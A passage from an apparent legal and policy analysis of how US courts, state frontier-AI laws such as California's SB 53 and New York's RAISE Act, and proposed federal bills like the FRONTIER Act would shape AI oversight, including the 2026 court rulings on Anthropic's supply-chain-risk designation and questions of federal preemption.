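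Federal judges seem to screen experts more strictly than they used to. In surveys by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, 75 percent of judges in 1991 had admitted all the expert testimony offered in their most recent civil trial, compared with 59 percent in 1998. The drop does not show that judges excluded the right experts.

A federal judge can also appoint a neutral expert, but in a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of judges had ever done so. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists to assess the claims of thousands of women who blamed silicone breast implants for diseases of the immune system. The panel reported two years later that the evidence did not show the implants caused such diseases. By then Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had been in bankruptcy for three years. Neutral experts on AI would probably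 be harder to find, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them.

Scientific uncertainty can help either side, depending on who has to prove the point. Under *Daubert* it usually hurts the injured person, who must show that the product caused the harm. In a free speech case it can hurt the state. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed a correlation with aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. Uncertainty often helps a federal agency defend its decision. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Court told judges to defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges with the same weak evidence about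 a chatbot could therefore rule against a family suing over a death, against a state that restricts the chatbot's speech, and in favor of a federal agency that approves the chatbot.

Much of this has hardly affected the AI rulings in the table, because several were decisions on requests for preliminary injunctions. At that stage judges usually work from written statements and apply the rules of evidence loosely. Technical evidence may matter more as cases go on. In Maine's privacy case, for example, the industry gave up two weeks after the judge allowed the state's computer scientist to testify.

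### Which disputes reach a ruling

The cases that courts decide are also a poor sample of all disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the standard explanation in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose an injured person sues for $10 million, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 70 percent chance of winning, the plaintiff expects $6 million after costs and the company expects to pay $8 million, so any settlement between those amounts is better for both. If the plaintiff thinks the chance is 80 percent and the company thinks it is 40 percent, the plaintiff expects $7 million and the company expects to pay only $5 million, so they go to trial.

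In this example, the case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 percentage points higher than the company's. In general, the gap must exceed the two sides' combined trial costs minus their combined settlement costs, all divided by the amount at stake. Large gaps are most likely in close cases, since both sides can usually see who will win the clear ones. Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of the cases that reach judgment, however strict or lenient the law was. If they are right, a 50 percent success rate against AI companies would be weak evidence of how many of their products are dangerous.

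Theodore Eisenberg, however, found in 1990 that plaintiffs' success rates differed considerably between types of case and were often far from half. Priest and Klein had themselves expected rates to depart from half where one side has more to lose. For example, a company that fears a defeat will encourage other suits will settle the cases it might lose and try those it expects to win. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that selection is usually only partial, so researchers can still learn something about the law from changes in success rates.

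Challenges to state laws are selected differently. A state rarely pays a company to drop its suit, but it can rewrite the law, as Colorado did. Companies also choose which laws to attack. xAI sued over image tools and training data, while no developer seems to have challenged the frontier-safety laws by July. All four of the table's rulings on state AI and algorithm laws came from free speech challenges, partly because laws that restrict or compel speech are easier to attack. These rulings don't show that judges would ignore technical evidence if a developer challenged a rule on testing models.

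### The two rulings on Anthropic

In 2026 two federal courts considered much the same facts about an AI model and reached opposite results. American defense agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use." Anthropic refused on February 26. It argued that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

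The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because Congress sends cases under one of the statutes, a 2018 law, directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

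| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | The department won, two to one, on September 25 |

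In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, and misapplied the 2010 law. She read that law as covering covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms. Her evidence on motive included Hegseth's threat, days before the designation, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. She also cited an official negotiating with the company, who wrote the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close."

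Lin also described the technology in detail. In its four-page justification, the department had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, that it could not see the department's prompts, and that the department and cloud providers tested every new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. These facts made the government's explanation look weak, yet Lin wrote in a footnote that the technical statement from Anthropic's head of public sector was "not necessary" to her conclusion.

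The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. In its view, a company can "manipulate" a product by controlling how it works, and can "deny" a function by refusing to allow it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered the argument that Anthropic has no remote "kill switch" by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a replacement model. The judges thought the military could not keep relying on old models "trapped in amber." The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation, so the free speech claim failed.

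The majority's technical point is correct, but it applies to every company that supplies AI models and keeps training new ones. Lin made a similar observation about defense software vendors in general. Anthropic differed in refusing to drop two restrictions, and whether that refusal counts as a security risk depends on the meaning of the statute. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law. The two courts disagreed about Anthropic's speech claim, but their different readings of "supply chain risk" did not come from different views of how Claude works.

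Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, thought that "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive because it appears in a list beside sabotage. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defense against foreign espionage into a way to pressure contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning. Henderson's reading seems better, since a law aimed at hidden threats is an odd tool to use against a company that states its conditions openly. But "any person" is broader than "adversary," and the majority could fairly give that difference weight.

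Judges' deference to the military also helped the government. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but found no basis for suspecting sabotage even with "maximum deference."

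Neither court decided the safety question behind the dispute, whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Lin's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* opened with that disagreement in March, but she did not need to resolve it because the department was free to choose another supplier either way.

Both rulings still stood in late November. On October 13, Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive.

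## What oversight would look like if courts did the settling

Judges rarely decide whether an AI system is safe, so courts would shape AI oversight mainly by deciding which state laws stay in force. The most important of these laws for companies that build the most capable models are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

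Both laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Publish it and follow it |
| Incident reports | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours |
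| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek it | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California also requires a public report on each new model and protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

Neither state approves a company's plan or its models. The plan must cover listed subjects, such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities and protects its models from theft, and the company must follow it. The state can punish a company for breaking its plan but not for writing a weak one. New York's bill originally would also have barred releases that posed "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after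 legislators agreed to drop that ban.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue.

Illinois has since joined the two states, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three as having enacted frontier AI laws. The Illinois law, SB 315, is the only one that also requires outside audits.

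### If most state laws survive

All of these duties would remain, and the largest developers would probably meet them with one set of documents, so three state legislatures would in effect write the national disclosure rules. Illinois's audits would be the strongest check on whether companies follow their plans.

But under SB 53, no state official could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The attorney general could only seek a penalty afterward. A startup that spent $2 billion on AI but earned $100 million would fall below the revenue threshold and would not have to publish a safety plan. These laws also address catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Other state laws and injury lawsuits would have to deal with smaller harms.

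The laws would also remain open to legal challenge. If a court ruled that SB 53 does not violate free speech, another company could still argue that the law burdens interstate commerce.

### If most of them fall

What oversight remained would depend on the judges' reasoning. A broad free speech ruling for xAI in its case over training data would first endanger duties to publish, including safety plans and reports on new models. Duties to report to officials are safer, so California would probably still receive incident reports, and employees would keep their whistleblower protections. But the state's emergency office treats incident reports as confidential, so outside researchers would lose most of what SB 53 gives them.

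A court could strike down an entire state AI law under the dormant Commerce Clause, but Congress could then let states pass it again, which it could not do after a free speech ruling.

Developers would still face tort liability and general laws against deception. Tort liability only weakly deters catastrophes whose damages no company could pay for. If a company voluntarily published a safety plan and secretly ignored it, the FTC or a state could accuse it of deceiving customers. The risk of such a case would give companies a reason to promise less. Developers that sell their largest models in the European Union would still have to assess serious risks and report incidents to its regulators.

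### If the circuits split

The three states with frontier laws are in different federal circuits, with California in the Ninth, New York in the Second and Illinois in the Seventh. If the Ninth Circuit upheld SB 53 and the Second Circuit struck down the RAISE Act, developers would still publish their plans for California, and New Yorkers could read them. One large state's publication requirement is therefore enough to make the plans available nationwide, even if courts elsewhere strike down similar laws.

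Reports to officials would not spread in this way. New York's office would lose its 72-hour reports, and its staff would have no right to see California's confidential ones.

Laws about what a product may do would produce larger regional differences. A company could offer an image tool in one circuit and have to disable it in another. This could last for years, because the Supreme Court often waits for appeals courts to disagree before it takes a case, and it can decline even then. A split over the frontier laws seems distant, since no developer was known to have challenged one by July 2026.

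### How long the cases take

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. The table shows how many doublings would occur during some of the lawsuits.

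| Dispute | From filing to | Months | Doublings at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exclusion under the 2010 law | Trial court judgment, August 2026 | Under 6 | About 1.5 |
| California's election deepfake law | Trial court judgment, August 2025 | 11 | 3 |
| California's training-data law | Still on appeal in late November 2026 | 11 | 3 |
| California's pork law | Supreme Court ruling, May 2023 | 41 | 11 |
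| New York's broadband price cap | Supreme Court refusal, December 2024 | 44 | 12 |

The best public models can now do some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. At this rate, that time horizon would double three times, to more than five working weeks, before a case as long as xAI's got past its first appeal. Twelve doublings would multiply it by about 4,000, but nobody knows whether the pace will last that long.

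The slowness of courts matters less when the legal question does not depend on the technology. Whether California may require companies to publish a safety plan is much the same question for a 2026 model as for a 2028 model. But when the outcome depends on technical facts, a verdict can come too late to apply to current products. The Tesla jury decided in 2025 whether a car from 2019 was defective, and a similar verdict on a chatbot might concern a model its maker had already withdrawn.

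Legislatures are slow too. The RAISE Act will take effect more than 18 months after New York's legislature first passed it. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about five times in that period.

### Courts, statutes and agencies compared

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, shows what a statute and an agency could do that courts cannot. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the rules for frontier developers. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a plan. This would include the startup that escapes SB 53's main duties. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need continuing assessment by an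 independent verification organization, a private body with a federal license.

| | Courts | Federal statute | Agency with powers like those in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months for an injunction, often years for a final answer | No general AI statute yet | First rules due in 180 days; emergency orders take effect at once |
| Action before harm | Only if some other law already imposes a duty | Yes | Yes, including suspending a model |
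| Technical staff | Judges, law clerks and the parties' experts | Committee staff and witnesses | Specialists and licensed assessors |
| Information | Internal documents from one dispute, often secret | Hearings and required reports | Full assessments, with edited copies for the public |
| Uniformity | Varies by circuit until the Supreme Court rules | National | National, but may change with the president |
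| Correction | A new case or a higher court | A new statute | A new rule |

The emergency power is the clearest difference. The secretary of commerce could issue a provisional order suspending a model that seemed to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would last another 90 days, so the secretary could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days without making a new finding. Until a final order was issued, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order. They could then review the final order only to decide whether it was unlawful or unreasonable.

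This concentrates power in one official, the secretary, who would have to consult the under secretary but would not need that person's agreement. An agency also acts only as quickly as its leaders want. The Commerce Department, which would run this system, apparently still has not published the list of state AI laws due in March.

The verification organizations would have more expertise than a judge's clerks, but developers would choose them, which creates a conflict of interest like the one that affects cannabis laboratories. To address this, the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules, requires a yearly report to Congress on the organizations' independence, and revokes an organization's license if a model it approved proves inadequately protected. But the bill also makes the organizations immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

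Courts can more easily obtain information that a company doesn't want to reveal. Under discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, plaintiffs can demand internal messages and question employees under oath. In the Tesla case, an expert for the victims recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. But judges often let companies keep such documents secret, and a confidential settlement may keep anyone else from ever seeing them. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI ended in such a settlement. The FRONTIER Act would give officials the full assessments on request and require developers to publish edited copies within 30 days. Officials could challenge excessive edits, but the public could not use the Freedom of Information Act to get the originals.

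An agency can usually correct its mistakes more easily than a court, which has to wait for a suitable case. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, the under secretary could raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers but could not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover that company.

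### Who should draw the line

LawAI's *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) makes the strongest case for patience. It argues that Congress should override state AI laws gradually, in response to real problems, and only in narrow areas where it has decided how to regulate. For example, a federal transparency law could replace the transparency section of SB 53 without affecting state laws on self-driving cars. Bullock points out that the airline deregulation law of 1978 barred state rules on fares, routes and services but did not affect state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning or pilots.

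Bullock's history of electricity shows courts and Congress acting in turn. Cities regulated electricity at first, and states took over from 1907. Courts then struck down state rules on sales across state lines, so in 1935 Congress put those sales under a federal commission and left local sales to the states. Judges later worked out which state rules the new law displaced. This suggests that court rulings can prompt legislation as well as replace it. But the 1935 law came about fifty years after the first homes got electricity, and there may be less time to settle the rules for AI. Bullock accepts that early state rules can be hard to undo, though he doubts that the state AI rules in force in 2025 imposed much of a burden.

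Fu and Phillips-Robins reach a similar conclusion from other technologies. When Congress has displaced state laws, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule, and it has tended to act after conflicting laws began to multiply but before they became entrenched. In 2016 it overrode Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food less than a month after the law took effect and substituted a much weaker federal standard. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, but in September 2025 they did not see a chaotic mix of conflicting state laws. Three states have since passed frontier AI laws, which brings AI closer to the point at which Congress has usually acted. The case for urgency is still modest, because the three laws are similar.

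Industry groups and free-market organizations want one federal rule sooner. The R Street Institute and the investment firm a16z rely on the patchwork argument, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office uses it to support the FRONTIER Act. The argument is weaker for safety plans than for rules on training.

EPIC, which opposes both the administration's approach to AI and the SECURE Data Act, defends the state laws as protections people already have. This objection is strongest against a moratorium that offers nothing in return, and weaker against the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which the three states' frontier laws don't provide.

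Just Security, a law and policy site, raises a different problem with the White House's March framework, which is its wording. The framework asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI and to keep "generally applicable" ones, but neither phrase has an established meaning in preemption law. Judges use "undue burden" in dormant Commerce Clause cases, where they weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits, and the framework doesn't mention benefits. The article also accuses the industry of telling legislators that general laws are enough, then arguing in court that those laws do not cover chatbots.

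Congress could avoid much of this trouble by listing the subjects it wants to take over, as the FRONTIER Act does. The June draft was broader. Bullock called it the best federal frontier framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The July bill answers part of that criticism by limiting preemption to three subjects. However, its ban on state laws has no end date, while the June draft's ban would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call.

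### Why a federal law would still need judges

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning three subjects: disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. Savings clauses protect four kinds of state law:

1. General laws that do not target AI developers.
2. Rules on how companies and people use AI, if they put no duties on developers about building or releasing models.
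3. Laws that protect minors from harm caused by AI.
4. Rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

Suppose Congress had passed the bill as introduced. A developer promises in its published plan that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. It then releases a model without that testing, and California sues for $1 million under SB 53. The developer argues that section 9 overrides the state law.

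The judge would first have to decide what "new" means. California would argue that its duties were already in force when Congress acted. The developer would argue that a duty is new if it goes beyond the federal ones. It could cite the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But judges don't have to follow a summary that Congress did not vote on, and in Maine Judge Walker refused to find preemption in senators' speeches. California could not count on the usual presumption in favor of state law either, because the Supreme Court declined to apply it in a 2016 case where Congress had written an express preemption clause. The developer's reading seems slightly better, because under California's reading the bill would leave in place the laws its sponsors wanted to replace.

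The next issue is whether the case concerns one of the three subjects. Section 9 covers disclosing a safety plan but does not mention following one, so California could argue that it is punishing the company for breaking its plan, not for failing to disclose anything. But the company broke a promise to get an outside test, and the section on audits covers evaluation by anyone other than the developer. California would have a much better chance if the company had instead broken a promise to store its model securely.

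California might avoid both problems by suing under its general law against unfair and deceptive business practices. That law does not target AI developers, so the first savings clause appears to protect it. The developer could object that the state was using a general law to regulate AI safety, which is the uncertainty Just Security describes. It could also claim conflict preemption, because a separate state case might get around one of the bill's limits on enforcement. The bill lets participating state attorneys general enforce its verification duties, but pauses a state's suit if the Justice Department sues over the same violation. California would probably win on the savings clause, but a company facing large penalties would have good reason to appeal.

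Timing could cause another dispute. Large developers would not have to publish a federal safety plan until a year after the bill became law, but section 9 has no such delay. If section 9 displaced SB 53 immediately, developers might spend up to a year with no legal duty to publish a safety plan.

Under floor preemption, states could exceed a federal minimum, and judges would have to decide which state rules are stronger. On November 19, 2026, three members of the House outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports, add penalties, and let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would be "a floor – not a ceiling," and states could adopt stronger protections. If the federal law required reports within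 72 hours, California's 15-day limit would be weaker, but its definition of an incident might be broader. Courts make similar comparisons under HIPAA, usually between individual provisions instead of whole statutes. Floor preemption would probably produce fewer lawsuits against strict state laws, but developers would still have to follow several sets of rules.

### Congress in 2027

The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), six members, three from each party, introduced it on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan listed no further action by September 9. Eleven other AI bills may have done a little better, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of those that cleared committee had reached the House floor.

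Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft of a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care would still give courts a role, since judges usually decide what such a duty requires.

All unfinished bills lapse in January. If Obernolte and Trahan's revised bill protects stricter state rules as planned, it will be closer to the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, two Democrats and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, had not released its text by November 19 and were still asking experts for advice. Preemption of state law will probably remain the hardest part of any deal, because a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and then the president's signature. Trump wants state laws overridden, while the SAFE AI Act's sponsors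 want to let states go further.
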